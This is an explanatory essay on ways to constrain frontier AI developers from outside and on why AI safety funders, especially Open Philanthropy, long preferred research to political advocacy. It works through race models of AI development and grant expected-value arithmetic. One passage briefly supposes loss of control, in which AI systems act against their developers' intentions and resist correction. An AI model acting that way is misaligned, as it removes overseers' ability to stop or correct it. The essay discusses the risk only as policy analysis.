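# Constraining AI developers from outside: the mechanisms, and why the AI safety community was slow to pursue them

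## What it means to constrain an AI developer from outside

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best-known American examples. Constraining such a company from outside means imposing a rule, cost or check that it cannot choose to drop. AI governance is a wider term for the rules, institutions and policies that shape how people build and use AI, and for the work of designing and promoting them.

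SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, defines a "frontier developer". According to the National Law Review, the term covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose "foundation" model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Such operations, or FLOP, are the usual measure of compute, the computing power used to train or run AI. The law places its heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

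Few companies can afford to develop a leading model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and projects that the largest training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep growing as they have. American organisations produced 64.5 percent of the notable models of 2024 and Chinese ones 24.2 percent. On that count, American legislators could regulate most frontier development if they chose to.

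### Private gains and shared harm

A company has ordinary commercial reasons to make its products safe. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) starts from this standard point in the economics of product safety, then shows where those reasons fall short. Customers reward safety only if they can tell how safe a product is. Some accidents also hurt people who never bought the product, and their losses, which economists call negative externalities, do not show up in the company's accounts.

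Both failures apply to frontier AI. Developers know what data they trained on, what went wrong during development and how a model did on internal tests, and Bengio and colleagues note that much of this never reaches outsiders. They give AI-made intimate images as a case of harm to third parties, since the victims are not the customers. The imbalance grows with larger accidents. *Certified Safe* (2024) points out that developers take most of the reward from success while the damage from failure spreads over whole populations. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) adds that the damage could exceed what a developer can pay. Past that point, further harm to others costs the company nothing extra.

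Competition makes this worse. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), warns of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Gan (2026) models such a race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Each lab decides how much of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable. A lab that advances faster is more likely to win a commercial prize, but it also leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up, which raises the chance of a catastrophe that destroys every lab's stake.

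Gan asks how much danger a month of delay must remove before a lab will accept the delay. If a common rule slows all the labs together, nobody loses ground to a rival, and the only cost of waiting is the monthly discount rate, r. A lab deciding alone demands much more:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, and it multiplies r because each lab counts only 1/N of the danger its own speed adds. The second term reflects the race for the prize. In it, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds against a rival, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the sum is about 8.3 percent a month, 33 times what the labs would require under a common rule. In this scenario, the racing labs get through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.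 Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 percent. If one lab slows to that pace alone, it achieves only 27 percent of the reduction, because its rivals slow down only a little.

These figures illustrate a mechanism and should not be read as estimates. Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that the labs would race at the speed the scenario assumed, so the model is not evidence that real labs race that fast. The gap between racing and a common rule keeps the same direction under other inputs, but its size depends heavily on them, shrinking from 69 percentage points to 21 when Gan starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe.

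Gan's benchmark also includes only the labs' joint payoff, leaving out losses to the rest of the world and benefits to customers. Even by this measure, the labs do better under a common rule than in a race. That may help explain why the heads of rival companies agreed in September 2026 that development should slow down, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports. A company that wants a slower race may still have no reason to slow down first.

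The theoretical case that companies underinvest in safety is stronger than the direct evidence. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts said safety research deserved more or much more priority. The survey measured opinions about the field's priorities, not what any company spends. The pressure to underinvest also varies, since a developer with a long lead has less reason to trade safety for speed than one with a rival close behind.

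### Company rules and outside constraints

Developers write rules for themselves in frontier safety policies, which are published documents that list the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025, and found in February 2026 that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary. Such a policy may be sincere and detailed, but the company that wrote it can rewrite it when keeping it becomes expensive.

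A rule constrains an AI developer from outside if the company cannot drop it alone. The same rule can be a company policy or an outside constraint, depending on what enforces it. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal safety controls, a team that checks those controls, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and, as Gan notes, carries no penalties, so a signatory could dismiss its auditor next year without breaking the law. President Trump has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). If Congress put the same steps into a statute with penalties, they would become outside constraints.

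SB 53 falls somewhere in between, because the state enforces rules that the company writes. It requires large frontier developers to write and publish a safety framework. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Even if a company can't drop a rule, the penalty may be too small to stop it from breaking the rule. For a company just above the law's $500 million revenue line, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and the largest developers earn many times $500 million.

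### The levers

The main ways to constrain a developer from outside act at different points in a model's life and draw their force from different places.

| Lever | Who acts | When | What gives it force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duties | Legislatures and enforcement agencies | Before release and after incidents | Fines for silence, false statements or broken plans |
| Licences | A regulator | Before training or before release | Going ahead without approval is illegal |
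| Control of compute | Governments, through chip makers and data centres | Mostly before training | Export bans and blacklists; no chips, no training |
| Liability and insurance | Courts and insurers | Courts after harm, insurers before it | Damages, premiums, refusal of cover |
| Audits | Outside examiners | During development, before release, then at intervals | A law that compels access and attaches consequences to failure |
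| Orders to stop | Governments or courts | At any point | Civil or criminal penalties |
| International agreements | States | At any stage the parties choose | Inspection, pressure from other parties, and each state's own law |

Disclosure duties require a developer to publish or report information such as its safety plans and serious incidents. Outsiders learn more, but the developer still decides whether to release a model. Under a licensing requirement, the developer can't release the model until it has satisfied a regulator.

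Compute controls limit access to the physical inputs for AI development. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and in November 2026 its Commerce Department moved against Chinese developers who rented restricted chips through data centres abroad (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). These controls have mostly been meant to hold back a rival country, which leaves open whether similar tools could make an American developer follow a safety rule.

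Liability makes a developer pay for harm it has caused. It is unclear how well existing law does this for AI, since it can be hard to trace an injury to one design choice, or to one of the several companies that built and ran the product. Compulsory insurance would put some of the pressure on developers before harm occurs, because an insurer that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to demand precautions as a condition of cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes using insurers in this way.

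In a third-party audit, an outside body examines a developer's models, practices or claims. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would require such audits and have the Commerce Department license the auditors. WLRN reports that it would also let the commerce secretary suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The government has already used older export-control law to similar effect. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* recounts how a directive in June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two of its models for every customer. Anthropic complied, but argued that a power to block unsafe models should rest on a transparent process set out in statute.

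In an international agreement, states promise each other to hold their developers to common limits. This addresses two weaknesses of national rules. A developer may move to a country with looser rules, and a government may hesitate to slow its own companies while those in other countries keep advancing.

A federal law can remove constraints as well as add them, because it can override state laws on the same matter, which is called preemption. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft package behind the FRONTIER Act would override, for three years, state laws on how developers build models. The net effect of such a bill depends on whether the federal duties are stronger than the state duties they displace.

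The timing of a constraint matters most for the worst accidents, such as loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' or users' intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. If the harm were large enough, paying damages afterwards would do little to help, so people who take this danger seriously tend to look for constraints that apply before training or release.

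### The AI safety community and its test for choosing causes

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders and organisations whose main concern is catastrophe from advanced AI. Its largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Devex's *3 ways evidence-minded donors can prioritize their giving* notes that the billionaire donors Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna founded it. It has worked on AI safety since 2015. Its leaders Berger and Oehlsen write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that one reason for this work is that companies have comparatively weak commercial incentives to invest in safety.

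The funder Coefficient Giving compares causes by three criteria, set out in its *Strategic Cause Selection*. Importance, or scale, is how many individuals a problem affects and how badly. Neglectedness is how little money and work the problem receives relative to its size. Tractability is how much progress an extra unit of money or work can be expected to produce. Holden Karnofsky developed these criteria around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which became Open Philanthropy, according to an Effective Altruism Forum entry by Pablo.

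The careers organisation 80,000 Hours turned the test into arithmetic in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, with "solvability" in place of tractability. The good that an extra dollar does is the product of three terms:

- scale: good done per percent of the problem solved
- solvability: percent of the problem solved per percent increase in resources
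- neglectedness: percent increase in resources per extra dollar

The middle units cancel, leaving good done per dollar. Neglectedness matters because one more worker adds 1 percent to a field of a hundred people but only 0.01 percent to a field of ten thousand.

Because the terms multiply, a single pessimistic judgement can make a cause look not worth funding. Someone who thinks legislators will never act on AI risk puts solvability near zero, and then the size of the danger and the number of people working on the politics of it hardly matter. Sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether achieving a policy goal would do more good than harm, is even more awkward. If a new law might make catastrophe more likely, the product could be negative, and extra money would do harm. Berger and Oehlsen quote a 2020 post in which Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the funder's AI governance work, asked whether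 tighter rules in America and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or shift development to states with lower safety standards.

Coefficient Giving now gives significantly more weight to importance and somewhat less to tractability, which it found difficult to judge over the medium term. Its example is early support for the movement to build more housing, which looked intractable but later won reforms in New York and California. One success chosen by the funder proves little about AI, but it does show that a low tractability score can be a forecast about politics, and such forecasts go out of date. A warning shot, meaning a visible but survivable AI incident that might move people to act, could change the score quickly.

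### Two claims about underinvestment

Critics of the AI safety community's record often conflate two complaints. The first is that AI governance received too little effort compared with technical safety research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended and detect when they do not. The second is that, within governance, advocacy received too little effort compared with policy research. Policy research studies what rules would work, while advocacy tries directly to change what officials, legislators or the public decide.

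Either complaint could be right even if the other is wrong. A funder could triple its governance budget and spend all of it on papers, or it could move money from papers to campaigns without changing the technical budget.

The evidence also differs. To compare governance with technical research, one can count people and grants, and researchers have tried to count the staff. Such counts show where the effort went, but not where it would have done the most good. The governance field could be small because funders overlooked an opportunity, or because they correctly judged that there wasn't much of one.

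Comparing the amounts of advocacy and policy research is harder, because the same people often do both. A think-tank fellow may write a paper and then brief a Senate office about it. In the funder's own account, Berger and Oehlsen list think tanks, academic centres, research on regulation and particular legislative proposals among the policy work they value. They say they have funded some of it but give no amounts. The case for more advocacy therefore rests more on what particular campaigns achieved, which is hard to judge because a bill can pass or fail for many other reasons. Uncertainty about whether the work helps or harms is also a bigger concern for advocacy, because a paper that recommends a bad law usually does less harm than a campaign that gets it passed.

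## Up to 2021: why the first researchers and funders held back from politics

People who worried about AI catastrophe preferred research to politics before they had much money to spend on either. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early version of the reasoning in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky 2008). He had co-founded the Singularity Institute, a small American nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He compared local strategies with majoritarian ones. A local strategy needs enough talent and money in one place to finish a particular task, such as designing a safe AI. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large group, such as a legislature or an electorate, to act in a certain way.

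Yudkowsky thought local strategies were usually more plausible. He argued that raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but far easier than achieving global political change. A movement takes years to build, and its members can't control its critical moments. History books also make success look more likely than it is, because they record the few movements that had an impact and omit the many that came to nothing. He advised people not to start such a campaign unless they were willing to devote their whole lives to it, and warned that one person's lifetime of work would still not be enough.

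In the terms funders later used, this is a claim about tractability. Yudkowsky allowed that some movements had succeeded, and he did not say that political change would be useless if achieved. His comparison also depends on who is choosing, since a campaign that would exhaust a dozen researchers may be well within the means of a foundation with billions of dollars.

Enforcement was another worry. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had raised the idea of restricting dangerous technologies worldwide. Yudkowsky's institute doubted that a restrictive treaty on AI would hold, because AI promised enormous benefits and would give whoever had it an edge over competitors. The institute worked instead on "Friendly AI", meaning AI that keeps its benevolent motives as it improves itself. Some writers doubted that governments would step in even after an "AGI Sputnik",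 a breakthrough that made artificial general intelligence (AGI) look close. AGI means AI with human-like ability across most tasks.

Yudkowsky was blunter in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a record of a meeting with Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell Labs. He said civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem and he did not expect that to change, "so our mission: just go do it". He planned to hold research workshops, gather people who could map the theoretical problems, and find the money to pay them. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, also took part, and a few years later he was running Open Philanthropy's AI governance programme.

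Other early writers did favour regulation, though they gave little detail. Bill Hibbard called for international rules to ensure that AGI would value people's long-term wellbeing. James Hughes wanted governments to set up agencies for AGI, as they had for earlier technologies, and to cooperate across borders. Most academics at the time did not regard AGI as a serious threat, which gave legislators little reason to act.

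The economist Robin Hanson favored relying on ordinary law. He argued that if AIs respected property rights, people would not need to care so much about what the AIs wanted. But somebody would have to enforce those rights against machines more capable than any human police force, and the enforcer would probably need AI that people could already trust. The technical problem of making AI trustworthy therefore looked like the one to solve first.

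But technical work also had a gap, because one team learning to build a safe AI would not stop another from building an unsafe one. Something would still have to make nearly all powerful AIs safe, or keep the unsafe ones from doing much damage, so policy remained an option even for people who preferred technical work.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about AI far more capable than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave priority to analysing the strategic situation and to building up people and institutions that could act on the analysis. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) then examined what would be distinctive about the political setting of such AI, and derived from this the considerations that deserve extra weight in long-term AI policy. These were criteria for judging policies, and someone would still have to write the policies and get them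 adopted.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) expressed the worry about competition as a mathematical model in which n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

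Only the winner's safety level matters after that. The AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

The larger μ is, the less taking risks helps a team relative to skill. If μ is 10, abandoning all precautions adds one point to a team's score, while skill can add up to ten. If μ is one half, skill can add at most half a point, so a reckless team can beat a much more skilful one.

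Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Take the case where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, so all the teams choose the same s. Suppose one of them trims its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is better than losing by s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is a slightly greater risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway. It wins one race in n, which makes the cost ε/n. Gain and cost balance when

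s = μ / (en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the formula gives a safety level of s = 1/2. If both teams started at a safer level, such as 0.8, each would have a reason to lower it. A team that cut its safety by 0.01 would gain 0.008 from better odds of winning and lose 0.005 from the added risk of disaster. Both teams would keep cutting until they reached 1/2, where the race ends in disaster half the time.

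If each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rival's, the equilibrium safety level is s = x / (en − e + 1), which is x/2 with the same numbers. The stronger team takes more precautions and still wins. The higher of two random capabilities averages two thirds, so the winner's safety averages one third, and the risk of disaster is 67 percent.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader needs to watch only the team in second place. It sets its safety level at s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, its safety level is 0.3. The second team could then overtake it only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster. If the leader were any more careful, the second team could overtake it and still have some chance of success. Two random capabilities differ by one third on average, so the risk is again 67 percent.

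Other inputs to the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give quite different risks of disaster:

| Race | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The zeros depend on the assumption that a team can buy complete safety at a known price, which no real developer can do.

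Halving the enmity lowers the risk in every column, because a team that can accept a rival's success has less reason to take chances. Raising μ also lowers it, since shortcuts then give a team less of an advantage. Going from two teams to five makes the race more dangerous here, but Armstrong and colleagues find one exception. An extra team can lower the risk slightly if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take chances, and having more teams makes a weak winner less likely.

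They were surprised to find that the race is always safest when no team knows anything about capabilities, even its own. They call this an information hazard, meaning true information that does harm. This matters for disclosure laws, because if developers had to publish their capabilities, two of them could learn that they are nearly tied and feel pressure to cut corners on safety.

Later work narrows that warning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are close and drop most of their precautions, or find that they are far apart and feel less pressure to race. On balance, the modelled race was less risky when capabilities were public than when each state knew only its own. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the same two effects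 among AI developers. Gan reviews newer models, including one by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. These papers all concern knowledge of capabilities, whereas a duty to publish safety plans, such as the one in California's SB 53, gives rivals different information.

### Where a regulator would enter the race

Armstrong and colleagues set up their model in a way that excludes regulation. Each team picks its own safety level, and nobody else can raise it. A team that cuts safety faces no penalty except a higher chance of its own failure. The teams choose once, without contracts, and people outside the race have no say, although a disaster might kill them.

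In the two-team case where no capabilities are known and μ and e are both 1, a regulator that required full precautions (s = 1) would take one point off each team's score, so the more capable team would still win. The risk of disaster would fall from 50 percent to zero, and each team's expected payoff would double from 0.25 to 0.5. Both teams would therefore support the rule, but neither would take full precautions alone, because if the other team stayed at s = 0.5, the careful team would win only one race in eight and its expected payoff would fall from 0.25 to 0.125. The risk of disaster would fall only to 44 percent. Gan's later model of racing labs has the same structure.

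A large enough fine could also work. Suppose the regulator fines a team f for each unit of safety it leaves out, where f is a fraction of the value of winning. With the same two teams, the equilibrium becomes s = 1/2 + f, so full safety requires a fine of half the prize per unit. If the prize were $100 billion, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would barely change a team's choice. The regulator would also have to be able to measure safety, which is a hard technical problem.

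Armstrong and colleagues saw some hope of managing the race. They suggested that people build trust between nations and groups, encourage teams to merge, and consider agreements that would let teams leave the equilibrium together. They also thought the model might be useful for "planning and regulating" AI. In *ai arms race*, a collection of discussions on the forum LessWrong, a reader suggests to Armstrong that the model could include a government regulator. Leaving one out made the mathematics simple, but it also meant that the model didn't test whether governments could regulate the race.

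In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI firms sign a Windfall Clause, a commitment to donate a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added this pledge to the race model. The pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing, which has the same effect as lower enmity. If e is 1 and every firm pledges half the prize to causes that the losers value as much as winning themselves, effective enmity drops to 0.5. With two teams, μ = 1 and all capabilities known, the risk of disaster then falls from 67 to 42 percent. The pledge has no effect if the losers see no value in the causes.

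Bova and colleagues found that firms often do better by joining, especially when the race is most dangerous. The clause would take effect only once every competitor had joined, to persuade firms to sign. Its weakness is that a firm that won the race to transformative AI might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it, as O'Keefe and colleagues had noted. The firm would then keep its promise only as long as it wished to.

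*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people behave as these models predict. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices immediately brought faster progress and more money, but added to a private risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Appetite for risk did not fully explain who chose the unsafe option. Early habits, the opponent's choices and the fear of falling behind also played a part. This supports the idea that competition itself erodes caution, though volunteers in an experiment are in a very different position from the board of an AI company, and each player risked only their own payoff.

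The case for regulation depends partly on whether unsafe developers bear the risk alone or share it with others. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race of many steps in which unsafe developers move faster and save the cost of precautions but bear the risk themselves, which gives them at least some reason to be careful. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster caused by the winner also ruins the losers, and no team considers the others' losses when deciding how careful to be.

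### A funder unsure which policies to want

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) began making grants for AI governance around 2015. It had far more money than the early researchers, so Yudkowsky's point about the cost of political change applied less to it, and it held back for a different reason.

Muehlhauser's *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020) begins with a case where philanthropy helped change a law. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it held more than 27,000 nuclear weapons. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the danger these posed, and Ash Carter, who had led a study of the problem, briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013.

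Muehlhauser offered this as proof that governing a technology can reduce catastrophic risk, and warned readers not to take it as a case for AI arms control. The episode also shows how closely research and advocacy can be linked. According to a memoir he quotes, Carter stayed after the briefing to draft the legislation with the senators' staff. The study mattered because its author was in the room with people who could act on it, and because they all agreed that loose nuclear weapons were dangerous and on what needed to be done.

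The funder lacked that agreement for AI. It cared most about "transformative AI", which it defined as software that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Muehlhauser was unsure whether tighter regulation would help or harm, since it might push development to laxer states. He was also unsure whether faster AI progress would be good or bad. It might make politics less zero-sum through economic growth, or it might leave too little time to solve the safety problems. In 2022, Katja Grace argued that people worried about AI had been too quick to dismiss slowing it down.

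Open Philanthropy illustrated the cost of sign uncertainty with two imaginary grants of $1 million. Each has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of social benefit. The first otherwise does nothing, so its expected value is

(0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) = 40 units

The second has a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm and a 40 percent chance of doing nothing:

(0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 100) = 20 units

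The possible harm doubles the price of each expected unit of benefit, from $25,000 to $50,000. A funder willing to pay at most $30,000 per unit would make the first grant and refuse the second, even though the second is twice as likely to help as to harm. If the chance of harm rose to 40 percent, the expected value would be zero however much the funder spent.

This calculation explains why the funder leaned towards research. If a study could show in advance whether a policy would do harm, the funder could drop the harmful ones, and the expected value would rise from 20 units back to 40, before subtracting the cost of the study.

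Muehlhauser described the arithmetic as ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The result depends on the probabilities, and nobody had measured the chance that a given AI policy would backfire. Two writers who put it at 5 and 20 percent may make opposite recommendations without either having much evidence. Technical research can backfire too, for instance if it makes AI more useful and speeds up the race. Muehlhauser granted that it was sometimes unclear whether technical grants would help or harm, but said he met this uncertainty more often in governance.

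Muehlhauser returned to the subject in 2021, in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, and described three bottlenecks. He wrote for longtermists, people who think that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. He estimated that there were only a few thousand of them in the world, and fewer still had the skills for AI governance. Funding other people might have solved this, but the funder did not know which goals to pay them to pursue. Research might have identified those goals, but it was hard to define projects that people with other motives could usefully carry out.

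Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field. They disagreed about whether faster AI progress made an existential catastrophe more or less likely, and about how AI was most likely to cause one. If anything, he thought they might agree less than they had a few years earlier. People working on biosecurity, another area that Open Philanthropy funded for its effect on the far future, seemed to have less trouble agreeing.

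Open Philanthropy could also turn down political work that looked good on balance. It compared each grant with the best alternative, and if a project fell below the threshold, the funder spent the money on another cause or saved it for later.

### What the money bought by 2021

Open Philanthropy listed 37 grants from 2015 to 2020 that it had made at least partly for their effect on AI governance. Seventeen date from 2020, compared with one from 2015 and four from 2016. For 22 of the 37, it estimated that more than 90 percent of the money supported governance. For another 11, it put the share below 35 percent because the recipients also worked on other things. The list sorts grants by these rough shares, not by size, so it shows the kinds of work the funder chose better than how much it spent on each.

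Most of the specialised grants went to universities and think tanks, including the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, the Center for a New American Security, RAND and the Wilson Center. Open Philanthropy also paid for scholarships and for career advice from 80,000 Hours. In 2017 it gave a grant to OpenAI, one of the companies that outside constraints would later have to bind, and counted between 35 and 90 percent of that grant as governance work.

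The funder made several grants to support the work of the political scientist Allan Dafoe, first at Yale in 2017 and then at Oxford in 2018. At a 2017 conference of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, Dafoe said that superhuman AI in strategically important areas was likely within several decades. He called for urgent research on "AI grand strategy", and said that designing and enacting effective global policy would both take much work. In his 2018 research agenda, he asked how the technology might develop, how states and companies would compete over it, and what good institutions for governing it would look like. By 2020 the funder was supporting GovAI, the governance centre that Dafoe led at Oxford.

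No entry on the list mentions a particular bill or public campaign. The funder did reach people in politics, but mostly by teaching them. Muehlhauser considered the Wilson Center's AI seminars helpful, which were for staff in Congress and the executive branch and some members of Congress. He also praised studies of semiconductor supply chains and of ways to check that AI systems are reliable. A government would need this knowledge to control compute or require audits, even if nobody had yet asked it to do either.

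The 2021 account was more practical. It recommended careers in government and advertised a technology policy fellowship that Open Philanthropy ran for people interested in American AI policy. Muehlhauser advised readers to build credibility over many years so that they could act once the goals became clearer. Following this advice would delay political work but make it easier to do later.

### When waiting pays

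The case for waiting is strongest when an early mistake would be hard to undo, when research is likely to settle the question soon, and when the opportunity will still be there afterwards. Open Philanthropy's second imaginary grant illustrates how these conditions trade off. Acting at once is worth 20 units. Suppose instead that the funder first spends a few years on research, which has a chance q of showing in advance whether the policy would do harm. In the meantime, opponents organise and the technology moves on, so the policy loses a share d of its effect.

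If the research succeeds, the policy is worth 40(1 − d). If it fails, the funder goes ahead anyway and gets 20(1 − d). Leaving aside the price of the research, waiting is better only if

(1 − d)(1 + q) > 1

If the research is certain to succeed, waiting is worthwhile as long as it destroys less than half of the policy's effect. If the research has a one in five chance of success, waiting is worthwhile only when the loss is below 17 percent. Muehlhauser thought a breakthrough was still possible within a few years, but his own account suggests that the chance of success was low. He said that several people, himself included, had tried for years to get more strategic clarity, and that it was not obvious they had much more of it than before.

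Under the formula, a policy that is as likely to do harm as good has an expected value of zero, so waiting loses nothing. Someone who thought American regulation had an even chance of handing the lead to a more reckless state was right, on that assumption, to keep studying. The weakness in the argument for waiting is that it treats all policies as equally doubtful. A law that expires after three years can do less lasting damage than a permanent one. If an expiry date cut the possible harm in the example from 100 units to 30 and left the benefit unchanged, the expected value would rise from 20 to 34 without any research.

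Some rules would have produced the missing knowledge. If developers had been required to report dangerous capabilities and serious accidents, researchers would have learned how the technology was developing, which was one of the things the funder was paying them to find out. Such a requirement might also have pushed few developers abroad, because it wouldn't have stopped them from building anything. But a legislature might not have passed it before 2021, when few politicians had heard of the danger and the most capable systems were much weaker than those that later worried the public. Even if Open Philanthropy was right about its chances in Congress in 2018, it may still have had good reason to draft a modest bill for later, as Carter's group did for Soviet weapons in a matter of weeks.

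How much delay the strategy could tolerate depended on when the important decisions would be made. Muehlhauser guessed that if an "AI crunch time", a period in which people made the decisions that mattered most, came this century, it would probably begin between 2025 and 2060 and last two to fifteen years. That range is wide enough to support different plans. Someone who entered government in 2021 would have had almost forty years to prepare if the crunch began in 2060, but only four if it began in 2025. A junior official with four years' experience rarely writes national policy, and a research field can easily spend that long debating its agenda.

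Advice to build credibility first therefore worked best if the crunch came late. If it came early, the community would immediately need experienced advocates, draft laws and allies in office, each of which takes years to acquire. Muehlhauser saw part of this problem, writing in a note to his forecast that many of the most important decisions might come before the crunch began, and that they would be hard to identify far in advance.

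## 2022 to 2024: the argument that slowing AI had been dismissed too quickly

By 2021 the largest funder of AI governance was paying for research and career training while it waited for clearer goals. One possible goal, slowing AI down, had few open supporters in the AI safety community. Scott Alexander, whose blog Astral Codex Ten is popular in that community, discussed it in an August 2022 essay (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022). He asked readers to imagine oil companies and environmental activists as parts of one "fossil fuel community" who all went to the same parties. He wrote that AI already worked like that, with two of the biggest safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest companies building the technology.

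Alexander explained why someone might want to be less friendly. Many people in AI safety believed that unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what people intend, could end the world, and that nobody yet knew how to align it. They saw delay as the best hope, and helping to advance AI worked against that. Even bad government regulation could cause delay. His examples were European rules against genetically modified organisms and American restrictions on nuclear power, which he thought had effectively stopped those industries.

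Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts replied that December. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, summarised the reasons Alexander gave against the idea:

- Campaigners would mostly slow the United States and the friendliest companies, so less careful developers would win the race.
- A worldwide agreement would avoid this, but coordinating the whole world looked extremely hard.
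- Campaigning would damage the community's friendship with AI developers, which gave safety a hearing inside the companies.

Grace's first guess was that slowing AI was "probably" right, though she did not claim to know. Her main complaint was that people had dismissed the idea without much thought. She understood slowing AI broadly, to include cutting AI funding, moving researchers from risky projects to safer ones, and halting a category of work until people could be confident it was safe. Requiring developers to obtain a licence before training a model would also count, even if the delay was only a side effect.

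### Whether there is a race to lose

Alexander's first reason assumes that AI development is an arms race. Grace examined this with three small games between two players. Building costs a player 1 unit, and a player who builds alone and survives takes 10 units from the other. The games differ in the chance that building leads to disaster, which costs each player 10 units. These are the average payoffs to one player:

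| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | Neither builds | Only you build | Only your rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (an arms race) | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| 50 percent | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| Certain | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

You do better by building if there is no risk of disaster, whatever your rival does, and by holding back if disaster is certain. If the risk is 50 percent, your best choice is to do the same as your rival, so two players who trust each other can both hold back, and neither would gain by building instead.

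If p is the chance of disaster, building alone yields 9 − 20p, which is positive only while p is below 45 percent. If your rival will build anyway, building too yields −1 − 10p and holding back yields −10, so building is better until p reaches 90 percent.

Grace cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 percent. At those odds, the payoffs in her game produce an ordinary arms race. But she chose the payoffs for illustration, and points out that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building AI. If the loss from disaster is set at 100 units, the first threshold falls from 45 percent to about 8 percent, while the second stays at 90 percent because in this game the world is no safer with one builder than with two.

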